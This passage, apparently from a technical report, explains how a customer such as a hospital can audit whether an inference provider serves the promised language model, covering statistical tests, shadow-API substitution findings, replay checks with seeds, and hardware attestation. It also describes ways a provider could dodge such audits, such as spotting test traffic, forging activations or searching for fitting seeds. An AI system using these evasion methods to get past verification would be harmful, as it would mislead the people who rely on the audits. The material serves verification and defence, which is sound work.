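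The test was more sensitive to fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on 1,000 programming examples. After one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though it used only Wikipedia prompts. The hospital might therefore detect an adapter without knowing what it was trained for.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 each, and flagged 11. If all 31 had been serving Meta's weights faithfully, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced one or two flags, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. They don't prove that the providers had swapped the model, because quantisation, a watermark that marks text as machine-written, or a badly implemented sampling setting would have had the same effect. Some endpoints' outputs differed more from those of Meta's weights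 than a different model's would have, so an honest serving mistake can produce a larger difference than a substitution.

The rank-based uniformity test (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, ICLR 2026) needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. Suppose the hospital sends the provider 200 ordinary prompts and, for each one, also generates 100 answers with M on its own server. It scores all 101 answers by how highly their tokens rank in M's predictions, puts them in order, and records the position of the provider's answer. If the provider runs M, every position is equally likely, whereas another model's answers will tend to fall near the end of the order, where the tokens are least likely under M.

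This method requires the hospital to generate 20,000 answers of its own and to have M's internal scores, so it doesn't work for closed models. But the hospital can use natural prompts and never has to repeat one. Zhu and colleagues report more statistical power than earlier methods with few queries, including against quantised models and harmful fine-tuning. *API-TAIL*, a study from a competing company, reports much worse results when only a tenth of the answers come from another model.

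### One-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. *One Token Is Enough* reports that when models were each asked thirty times to name a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always chose 42, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. An auditor can therefore test an endpoint by comparing how often each answer occurs there and at a trusted reference, using about one token per reply.

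The full test has ten such questions (numbers, colours, animals, a coin flip and so on) in four languages. For 165 models on OpenRouter, it took 326,047 requests and cost $34.44. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between two different models' answers. At the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, both rates were 7.3%. With eight questions and about 120 requests, they rose to 10.6%.

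The 7.3% comes from comparing each model with all the others, most of them unrelated, so it is a poor guide to how well the test would detect a 4-bit copy of M. The test also excludes models that always reason in hidden text before answering, because their one-word reply isn't a direct draw from the model's probabilities.

A more serious problem for the hospital is that the same model can answer differently depending on the provider. The median distance between two providers' answers from the same model was 0.23, and 10 of the 34 provider pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Even Microsoft's and OpenAI's versions of GPT-4 were 0.39 apart. If an auditor set the threshold using only M's answers on the hospital's own servers, an honest provider could easily fail the test.

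The same measurements produced a case that resembles Cursor's. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own flagship model, was 0.14 from an open-weight Qwen model, about the distance between two halves of one model's answers. *One Token Is Enough* presents this as a statistical result and doesn't accuse anyone of fraud.

Miao and colleagues use similar questions but turn the comparison into a single p-value. Their audit asks five multiple-choice questions, with 250 requests in total, and computes a p-value $p_j$ for each question. It combines them with the Cauchy combination test, which, with equal weights, is

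$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\big((0.5 - p_j)\pi\big), \qquad p \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}.$$

Suppose the five p-values are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.001. The tangent term for 0.001 is about 318, so $T$ is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005, whereas the average of the five p-values is 0.36. One question on which the models clearly differ is therefore enough to detect the difference, which is useful because the auditor doesn't know in advance which question that will be.

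They tested this on all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models and reported high detection rates when one model completely replaced another. For the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents once the auditor had stored the reference answers. They also found that small changes to the configuration could make the right model fail the audit, and that some models were much more sensitive to this than others.

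An auditor can watch for changes even more cheaply if the endpoint returns token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports detecting a single step of fine-tuning this way.

Some applications need tool calls rather than prose, such as a call to look up a drug in the hospital's database. The auditor could treat the choice of tool as another multiple-choice question, presenting the same situation many times and comparing how often M and the endpoint choose each tool. M and the endpoint would need identical tool descriptions, because these affect the choice. The error rates above come from text answers, so the auditor would have to measure new ones for tool calls.

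### The shadow API study

The most detailed evidence of model substitution in practice comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of "shadow APIs". These unofficial services resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they send the requests. Customers use them because the official services are expensive or unavailable in their country.

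The researchers started with code that accompanied papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called language models over the internet, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the same addresses and found 17 services in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Eleven of the 17 used OneAPI, an open-source gateway, or software derived from it, so their customers' requests passed through a program much like the hospital's. Four services had closed by the time the study appeared.

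Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models at each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints. LLMmap matched 11 of them (45.83%) to a different model from the one advertised. It matched another three to the advertised model, but at a distance more than 25% greater than for the official endpoint.

| Model on sale | Nearest match | Services |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
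| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek V3 (0324) | A |

The first four rows cover six endpoints and show what one would expect from a provider trying to save money, though DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat may differ only in whether the model reasons before it answers. The other five endpoints are harder to explain as fraud. GPT-5 costs more to use than GPT-5 mini, so a provider would lose money by serving it in place of GPT-5 mini. Either LLMmap confused closely related models, or these services were sending requests to whatever models they had available. It would therefore be wrong to report that the 45.83% of endpoints that failed the fingerprint test all sold a cheaper model.

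Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built six endpoints to measure the error rates, three that served the advertised model and three that substituted another. The researchers also ran Gao and colleagues' test on these endpoints.

| Test | Correct decisions | Honest endpoints flagged | Substituting endpoints missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 96.00% | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Model Equality Testing | 88.33% | 4.67% | 18.67% |

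At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance alone can't account for 11. But the testbed had only three honest endpoints, and a real reseller may add prompts and settings that those three didn't have. All three substitutions also applied to all of the traffic, so the table doesn't show how well either test would detect a provider that diverted a tenth of it.

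On the real services, the result of the second test depended on the questions. The test flagged 11 of the 24 endpoints when the prompts came from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 16 when they came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-5 at service H passed with the AIME questions but failed with the GPQA ones.

LLMmap matched the GPT-5 endpoints at services A and E to GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, yet their accuracy on AIME fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. A model that small should have done far worse, so simple substitution doesn't fit these two results. The researchers suggest that a substitute can keep up on standard tests, and they support this by comparing Qwen2.5-7B with the official GPT-4o mini. Qwen2.5-7B nearly matched GPT-4o mini on GPQA, with 42.93% against 44.61%, but it scored only 3.33% against 14.44% on AIME, so the comparison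 doesn't explain why the two GPT-5 endpoints lost so little on that test.

It seems more likely that LLMmap identified the wrong model. Its distances for the two endpoints were 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 for the official GPT-5, so GLM-4-9B was the nearest entry in the database but not a close match. The endpoints could have run a strong model that the database lacked, or GPT-5 itself behind an added prompt. Gao and colleagues' test flagged both endpoints on both sets of questions, so something was different about them, but the evidence that they ran GLM-4-9B is much weaker.

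The other odd result should worry a hospital more. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, fell from 83.82% at the official endpoint to about 37% at each service. On a legal test, it fell by 40 to 43 points. The researchers guess that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. The three services' results were almost identical, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier.

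A hospital that checked only the model's identity would have approved all three endpoints. It should also send the provider medical questions with known answers and compare the score with M's score on its own servers. The study found no relationship between the price of these services and lost accuracy.

### Partial substitution and honest differences

The tests become much weaker when the provider diverts only some requests. The maximum mean discrepancy is a squared distance between two averages, and mixing in a fraction $\epsilon$ of answers from another model moves the endpoint's average only that fraction of the way. So

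$$\text{MMD}(P, Q_\epsilon) = \epsilon^2 \, \text{MMD}(P, R).$$

If a tenth of the answers come from the other model, the signal is a hundredth as strong as with complete substitution, while the random variation between samples stays about the same.

Honest providers may also use different settings, which makes substitution harder to detect. If an auditor sets the threshold high enough to pass every honest provider, the test may miss a small amount of substitution. *API-TAIL* tries to separate the two effects. A difference in settings usually shifts all of an endpoint's answers a little, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that are very unlike M's. The method scores each answer separately, corrects for the overall shift and counts the outliers.

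**The score.** The auditor runs M on the returned text and records how surprising each token was. A token to which M gave a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of $-\ln 0.001 = 6.9$, and one with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7. M's probabilities also determine how much surprise to expect at each position. For a whole answer at temperature $T$, the score is

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}},$$

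where $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, $H_t$ is its expected value and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. Answers that M wrote at this temperature should have scores around 0, and few should exceed 3.

**Temperature alignment.** The auditor doesn't know which temperature the provider used, so the method tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores of all the answers sum to nearly zero. If an honest provider runs M at a higher temperature, all its answers look too surprising at first, and the alignment removes most of this effect. It does little to hide a substitute model. In one setting, replacing a tenth of the answers moved the fitted temperature only from 0.50 to 0.57, so many of the substituted answers still looked strange.

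The tail count is the number of answers that still score above 3. The auditor flags the endpoint if this count exceeds a threshold $\tau$. To set $\tau$, the auditor runs M locally in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates many honest audits in each. The auditor then takes the 95th percentile of the tail count for each configuration and uses the largest as $\tau$. For 200 requests, $\tau$ was between 5 and 8.

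Suppose the hospital sends 200 requests, the threshold is 5, and 1% of M's own answers score above 3. An honest endpoint would have about two such answers and would exceed the threshold in about 1.6% of audits. Now suppose the provider diverts a tenth of the requests to a smaller model, 35% of whose answers score above 3. The expected count is

$$180 \times 0.01 + 20 \times 0.35 = 8.8,$$

and the test would flag the endpoint about 91% of the time. If the substitute were so similar to M that only 10% of its answers scored above 3, the expected count would be 3.8 and the power only about 18%.

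*API-TAIL* tested the method on endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, using both short answers with fixed settings and longer ones with the provider's defaults. On the 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.069. The researchers simulated substitutions by mixing real answers from other models' endpoints with answers they generated from the claimed model. With 200 requests and a tenth of them diverted to another model, the power to detect substitution was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, and the median was 0.99.

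The three weaker settings all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model.

| Where the old release ran | Type of answer | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside provider | Short | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| An outside provider | Long | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| The developer's platform | Short | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| The developer's platform | Long | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the power was at most 0.07 even when a quarter of the requests went to the old release, and sending more requests didn't help. The same model was fairly easy to detect on another provider's servers, so a substitute's setup can hide it completely. This matters to the hospital because serving an outdated copy of M is one of the more likely mistakes a provider could make.

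The test also almost never flagged three endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B quantised to roughly 4-bit weights. If the safety committee has approved M only at 16 bits, it can't rely on this test to enforce that decision. But an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although it advertised the right model.

The choice of which configurations to treat as legitimate matters as much as the score. When the researchers left settings that penalise repeated words out of that set, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. Auditors therefore need to find out how honest providers run a model before they can identify dishonest ones.

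The weight a flag deserves depends on the test's false-alarm rate as well as its power. Suppose one provider in ten diverts a tenth of its traffic. For long answers from Gemma, the test had a power of 1.00 against its main substitute and a false-alarm rate of up to 0.069. At those rates, only about 62% of flagged providers would be substituting. For long answers from Qwen, the power was only 0.69, but the false-alarm rate was at most 0.002, so about 97% of flagged providers would be substituting, and a flag would give the hospital a much stronger case against its provider.

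*API-TAIL* also ran adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and of the rank-based test under the same rules, with short answers and a tenth of the requests diverted. Both had zero power. TokenRhythm, the company behind the study, chose the adaptations and the configurations, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. But the $\epsilon^2$ in the formula would lead one to expect this result for Gao and colleagues' test. An audit with *API-TAIL* cost at most 16 cents in requests and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The audit needs M's weights, so it wouldn't work for GPT-5 or Claude.

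Miao and colleagues estimate $\epsilon$ itself. They store the answer distributions of M and of several candidate substitutes, then find the mixture of these distributions that best fits the endpoint's answers. In simulations, the estimates became more precise with more requests. The method assumes that the provider diverts a constant share of requests and that its substitute is one of the candidates.

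### When the provider recognises the test

A provider that can tell test prompts from ordinary ones could answer the tests with M and everything else with a cheaper model. The endpoint would then pass, but the estimate of $\epsilon$ would be correct only for the test traffic, not for the doctors' requests. The easiest tests to recognize are those that use published prompts, including LLMmap's, and those that send the same unusual question fifty times in an hour.

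The best general defence is to make the tests look like normal work. The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* both accept ordinary prompts and use each one only once, and Zhu and colleagues list the lack of a detectable pattern among their method's main advantages. The hospital could write fictional consultations in the same format as real ones and send them through the notes application, with the usual credential, at random times during busy hours. If it used a separate test account, it would learn only how the provider treats that account.

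The one-word questions are less natural in a hospital's traffic. *One Token Is Enough* argues that an auditor can reword them endlessly, because the fingerprint depends on the model's tendencies rather than on any particular wording, but it leaves testing this to future work. Even reworded, a request for a random animal would stand out among thousands of clinical notes.

### What a pass does not prove

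Suppose the hospital sends 200 well-disguised requests and the provider passes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues describe such a result as "absence of evidence of substitution rather than proof of authenticity". How reassuring it is depends on the test's power to detect the substitutions the hospital is worried about. A pass on *API-TAIL* is good evidence that the provider isn't sending a tenth of the requests to an unrelated model. It is almost no evidence about whether the provider is using 4-bit weights or an old release with the wrong settings.

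A test of behaviour also cannot identify the weights. Somebody could train another model to imitate M closely enough to pass, although a closer imitation is likely to save the provider less money. The digest in the register applies to one exact set of files, and no number of matching answers can show that the provider loaded them.

A pass also applies only to the period of the test. The provider could change the model the next morning, so the hospital has to repeat the test from time to time. The hospital can't use new prompts to determine which of the 2,000 logged requests M answered. For the 10:42 note, the evidence has to come from the logged prompt and answer.

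## Re-running logged requests to check the model

The gateway stored the prompt and the draft note from 10:42, and the hospital has its own verified copy of M. The hospital can therefore do a replay check, which means running M on a logged request to see whether M could have produced the logged answer. Replay checks use requests that doctors have already made, so the auditor can choose which ones to check after the provider has answered. This prevents the provider from using M only for the requests that will be checked.

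### Why M doesn't repeat itself

If the auditor sent the 10:42 prompt to M again, M would almost certainly produce a different note, because its tokens are drawn at random. Even if both servers used the same random numbers, rounding could make the notes differ.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 101. On a graphics processor, the order depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests in progress, so M's scores vary slightly from run to run. When two tokens are nearly tied, these variations can change which one the server selects.

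*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and gave 80 different answers. The paper adds that special software can remove this variation if the model, the hardware and the inference software all stay the same. A hospital and its provider will rarely have all three in common.

A single different token also changes everything after it. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of "the cat sat on" and "the cat sat beside", which lead to different continuations. The auditor therefore has M process the prompt and the logged note together rather than write a new note. At each position, the auditor checks which token M would have selected after the logged text so far.

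Checking the note takes less compute than writing it. To write 412 tokens, the provider's server ran the model about 412 times in sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it. The checker already has all the tokens, so it can process the 1,840 prompt tokens and the 412 answer tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this gives three to five times the throughput. If all 2,000 overflow requests were as long as the 10:42 one, checking them would mean processing about 4.5 million tokens, which would cost about $2.25 at M's input price of $0.50 per million. The hospital could therefore afford to check every overflow answer.

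### What the log must contain

The auditor has to reproduce everything that affected M's choice of tokens. The 10:42 record contains little of it.

| Item | Why the auditor needs it | In the 10:42 record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers of the prompt's tokens, after the chat template | A different template or a hidden system prompt changes M's predictions | Only the messages |
| Identifiers of the answer's tokens | Different sequences of tokens can produce the same text | Only the text |
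| Temperature, top-k and top-p | They affect which token the server selects | Only the temperature |
| Seed | It determines the random numbers | No |
| Checkpoint digest, precision and any adapter | They identify the model to run | Only the name lab/m |
| Inference software version and processor type | They affect rounding and how the server uses the seed | No |

The top-k filter discards all but the k most likely tokens, and the top-p filter keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

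Token identifiers are easy to leave out of the log. Suppose M wrote "hypertension" as two tokens, "hyper" and "tension". If the log contains only the text, the auditor's tokeniser might turn the word into a single token, and the check would test a choice that M never made. A provider that runs vLLM can return the identifiers for both the prompt and the answer.

Rinberg and colleagues propose logging the seed, the exact model release and the code version with every input and output. Nobody should be able to predict or influence which records their verification server re-runs. The hospital could meet this condition by giving a witness the root of its log before drawing the sample.

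### How a seed determines the next token

Many inference servers, including vLLM, select tokens by a method called Gumbel-Max sampling. The server uses the seed to generate a random number, or noise, for every token in the vocabulary. At temperature $T$, it then computes

$$z_i = \ln p_i + T g_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1 and $g_i$ is its noise. The server selects the token with the highest $z_i$. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, whose shape ensures that, at temperature 1, each token wins with exactly its own probability.

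Suppose only three tokens are possible at some point in a note, and the temperature is 1. The table compares M with a substitute that uses the same noise.

| Token | Noise | Probability under M | M's total | Probability under the substitute | Substitute's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.31 | 0.85 | **0.04** |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.05 | −2.90 |

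M selects the second token, although the first is twice as likely, and the substitute selects the first. An auditor who found the first token in the log would need the seed to work out that M would have selected the second. Without the seed, the auditor would have no reason to be suspicious, because the first token is M's most likely choice.

The temperature affects how often this happens. The 10:42 record has a temperature of 0.2, which makes the noise count for only a fifth as much as it would at a temperature of 1. M's totals would be −0.47, −0.90 and −2.28, so both models would select the first token and this position would give no evidence of substitution.

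### Scoring many tokens

Karvonen and colleagues turn these comparisons into a score called Token-DiFR, short for "Token-Divergence-From-Reference". If $t^*$ is the logged token and $\hat{t}$ is the one the checker would have selected, the score is

$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}.$$

The checker computes both totals with M. If the tokens match, the score is 0. In the example, the substitute's token gets a score of $0.30 - (-0.31) = 0.61$.

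Mismatches usually have much lower scores when the provider is running M correctly. If the second token's noise had been 0.9 instead of 1.5, M's two highest totals would have been −0.304 and −0.311. A small rounding difference on the provider's server could have reversed their order, but the resulting score would have been only 0.007. The auditor caps very large scores, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from servers known to run M correctly.

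Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They generated answers to 2,000 prompts, up to 512 tokens each, first with the correct settings on several kinds of hardware and software and then with deliberate errors. This table shows how often the logged token was the one the checker would have selected.

| How the server ran the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
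| Same processor and software as the checker | 99% | 100% |
| Correctly, on an older type of processor | 99% | 97% |
| Correctly, with different inference software | 99% | 95% |
| With 8-bit weights | 97% | 97% |
| With 4-bit weights | 92% | 93% |
| With the wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

Most tokens are so predictable that the random numbers rarely matter, so even the wrong seed gave a match at least three-quarters of the time. For the Qwen model, an honest server on an older processor matched no more often than one with 8-bit weights. This model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its weights, and other requests on the server can affect which ones. The hospital should therefore calibrate the check on the type of processor the provider uses.

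Karvonen and colleagues use the AUC, or area under the curve, to measure how well the scores separate faulty servers from honest ones. This is the chance that a random batch of tokens from a faulty server scores higher than one from an honest server. It is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. For 4-bit weights in the Qwen model, the AUC was 0.978 with batches of 100 tokens and 0.9993 with batches of 300.

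The ordinary AUC covers every possible false-alarm rate, including rates too high to be useful. A stricter version counts only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. Its values for the Qwen model were lower:

| Error | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens kept at 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
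| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The test missed the temperature change because honest runs on different processors varied too much. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

A single note of 412 tokens could therefore reveal 4-bit weights. Detecting a smaller change might take 10,000 tokens, or about 24 notes, and the result would apply to the group rather than to any one note. Checking all 2,000 overflow notes individually at a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 20 of them even if M had written every one.

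These experiments used a temperature of 1, so the hospital would need new thresholds for notes generated at 0.2. They also didn't include answers from a different model, such as lab/m-mini. A different model should be easier to detect than a quantised copy of M, because its probabilities usually differ more from M's.

Rinberg and colleagues applied the same score to four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 real chat prompts. They found that rounding left the next token undetermined at only about 2% of positions. They wanted to stop attackers from hiding stolen weights in answers, so they measured how much information an attacker could hide, rather than how often the check identified the wrong model. On Qwen3-30B, they limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the text could carry, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

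In a side result that matters more to the hospital, they found that about 0.1% of the tokens Qwen3-30B had sampled correctly received the worst possible score. If such tokens occurred independently, about a third of correctly sampled 412-token notes would contain at least one, so the auditor shouldn't reject a note because of one such token.

### Checking internal values

A provider can supply more detailed evidence than the tokens. While processing a token, a model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. The provider can save a compressed summary of these, and a checker with M's weights can run M on the same text and compare its activations with the summary.

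TOPLOC, one such method, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails to detect quantisation. But when they calibrated a threshold for each model, they detected 4-bit weights from the same data within a few tokens.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with answers generated on computers around the world that its developers didn't control. Validators used TOPLOC to check the answers up to 100 times faster than the computers generated them, and could save time by checking only a random sample of batches. Operators earned a reward for each valid batch and received a penalty for each invalid one, but couldn't tell in advance which batches the validators would check.

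Karvonen and colleagues propose a smaller summary, called Activation-DiFR. The provider and the checker use the same random matrix $P$ to reduce their activations, $a$ and $\hat{a}$, to short lists of numbers, then measure the distance between them:

$$d = \|Pa - P\hat{a}\|.$$

The method detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B from two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 on the stricter measure. With four tokens, it scored 1.000 on both measures. Across the models tested, it needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy.

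*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a method that uses probabilities instead of activations. For each token, the provider returns the most likely candidates and their log probabilities, which take up 25 to 31 bytes for 20 candidates. The checker recomputes these values at ten random positions and compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This could be the easiest of these methods for the hospital to adopt, because some services already return token probabilities.

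Singh tested it on a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

| What the operator ran | p-value |
|---|---|
| The correct model | Above 0.999 |
| An 8-bit copy | About 0.150 |
| A model with 1 billion weights | About 0.006 |

The method accepts an operator only if the p-value is at least 0.95. An honest operator and the checker compute almost the same numbers from the same text, so the p-value is close to 1. If the two sets of numbers were independent samples, 95% of honest operators would fail. An auditor who used the usual 5% level would have accepted the 8-bit copy. Singh reports that the test separated honest and dishonest operators perfectly, but these are a developer's results for one small model.

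### Whether M wrote the answer

A provider could defeat TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR and LOGIC by writing the note with lab/m-mini, running M once over the finished text and returning M's activations or probabilities. The checker would get nearly the same values and accept the note. Karvonen and colleagues say such evidence proves "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

Singh argues that LOGIC would catch a provider that processed the prompt with the right model and then switched to a cheaper one. It would if the provider returned the cheaper model's probabilities, but not if the provider computed the right model's probabilities afterwards and returned those. Singh also criticises TOPLOC for checking only the prompt, but Karvonen and colleagues describe a checker that re-runs the provider's output under both methods.

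They also argue that forging the values would save a provider nothing, since it would still have to run M. That is only partly convincing, because running M over finished text is three to five times as fast as generating the text with M. If lab/m-mini cost a tenth as much to run as M, writing the note with lab/m-mini and then using M to forge the values would cost roughly 30% to 43% as much as generating the note with M. The provider would still need enough memory to load M, which might reduce the saving.

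A shared seed answers the objection better. The prompt, settings and noise together almost fully determine M's tokens, so a note from lab/m-mini would contain many that M wouldn't have produced. The provider could use M to find and replace those tokens, but it would then be delivering M's answer. Honest providers do something similar to save time. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to check such answers but haven't tested it. It would require the provider to log how the server selected each token.

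The hospital must choose the seed and send it with the request, because a provider that could report the seed afterwards could search for one that fitted its answer. If lab/m-mini gave a one-word answer to which M assigned a probability of 10%, the provider would need to try only about ten seeds, on average, to find one that would have made M give the same word. This search would be impractical for a long note. The provider must also use a known method of turning seeds into noise, since it could otherwise claim whatever noise suited its answer. vLLM's method is public, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend that other providers adopt a common one.

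The hospital should send a new random seed with every request. If only some requests had seeds, the provider could use M for those and a cheaper model for the rest.

### Requests without a seed

The notes application sent no seed at 10:42, so the auditor can't recover the noise. The hospital can still measure how improbable the note's tokens are under M, as *API-TAIL* does. Karvonen and colleagues tested a simple version, the average surprisal (negative log probability) per token, and found that it needed about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect errors such as quantisation.

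A dishonest provider can also defeat that simple test. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit Llama model until its average surprisal matched that of the original. The test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit weights. For the 10:42 note, the hospital can at best show that M could plausibly have written it.

The two measures are useful together when a provider ignores the seed, as some do with settings they don't support. With the wrong seed, Llama 3.1 8B's average Token-DiFR score rose from 0.00 to 0.51, but its average surprisal rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. A high Token-DiFR score with normal surprisal therefore suggests that the provider ran the right model with different random numbers.

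At a temperature of zero, the server always selects the most likely token, so the check needs no seed. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues used this method to audit five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, with about half a million tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of a 16-bit reference. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit copy, which is what the company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but the last two used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explained much of their difference. An auditor who had the messages but not the prompt's tokens could easily have concluded that those two companies were serving a different model.

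A provider could also cheat by running M only when the temperature is zero. The doctors' notes use 0.2, so an audit at zero might not apply to them.

### Who can run the check

**The hospital can check its own servers.** It has the weights and can log everything in the table of required items. If an engineer loaded a test checkpoint and the server didn't record it, a replay check could still reveal that the afternoon's answers didn't come from M. The checker should run on a separate machine that the engineer can't change.

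To check the overflow, the hospital can use M's public weights, but it also needs the provider's cooperation. The hospital's contract could require the provider to accept seeds, return token identifiers and disclose its sampling method, software version and processor type.

A closed provider can re-run its own logged requests to find mistakes, but its customers can't repeat the check because only the provider has the weights. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that made the server choose 1% of tokens at random from the most likely candidates. Token-DiFR detected it in Llama 3.1 8B with a modest number of tokens. For Qwen3-30B, detecting the subtler version of the fault required a scoring rule that focused on rare, large mismatches. A provider could run such checks continuously, but its customers would have to trust the results it reported.

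**An outside body with the weights** could check a closed provider's answers on behalf of customers, but the provider would have to trust it with the weights, and the hospital would have to let it process patients' notes. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verification server almost entirely offline, which would reduce the risk of either the weights or the notes leaking. They propose this for a provider's internal security, but an outside body could do the same.

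*VeriLLM* (2025) proposes public checking for networks of independent computers. The provider commits to the values it computed, and a verifier that gets different values can dispute them by submitting Merkle proofs of the mismatch. If re-running the model doesn't settle the dispute, the system uses a cryptographic proof instead. One honest verifier is enough to expose a false result, so the hospital wouldn't have to trust all of them. The scheme would suit M, because anyone can download its weights, but each verifier would still need hardware powerful enough to run it. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check an answer without re-running the model.

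## Hardware attestation of the running model

Attestation provides evidence about the machine that wrote a note, whereas a replay check tests whether M could have written it. A chip in the provider's server signs a statement about the software loaded there, and the hospital checks the statement before sending a patient's text. If the statement also covers the weights and is tied to the note, the hospital can tell which weights produced the note without rerunning M.

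Hardware attestation requires the model to run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose contents the server's operating system and administrators can't read or change. Cloud companies often provide a TEE as a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual computer inside the protected area. The graphics processor must also support TEEs. According to *Attestable Audit* (2026), NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations do.

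### From a key in the chip to an answer

Suppose the provider runs M in a confidential virtual machine. Before the gateway sends the first overflow request of the day, it checks the machine:

1. The chip's maker has already built a secret signing key into the chip and issued a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a digest of the software it loads. This digest is the measurement, $m$.
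3. The measured software checks the weights as it loads them.
4. The software creates a session key pair and keeps the private half inside the TEE.
5. The hospital's gateway sends a nonce, $n$, which is a random number that it uses only once.
6. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and a digest of the session's public key, $pk$:

$$\text{report} = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(m \,\|\, n \,\|\, H(pk)\big).$$

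7. The gateway checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and compares $m$ with the expected measurement and $n$ with the number it sent.
8. The gateway encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the session's private key can read it. The answer returns over the same connection.

Without the nonce, the provider could send a report from before it changed the software. Without the session key, it could produce reports on a machine running the expected software while answering the doctors' requests on a machine running something else.

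The ordinary processor and the graphics processor each produce a report. Phala, which sells attested inference, writes in *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* that the ordinary processor's report covers the bootloader, the operating system and the application. The graphics processor's report covers its firmware, its secure-boot status and the program loaded on it. The hospital should check both, because M does most of its computing on the graphics processor.

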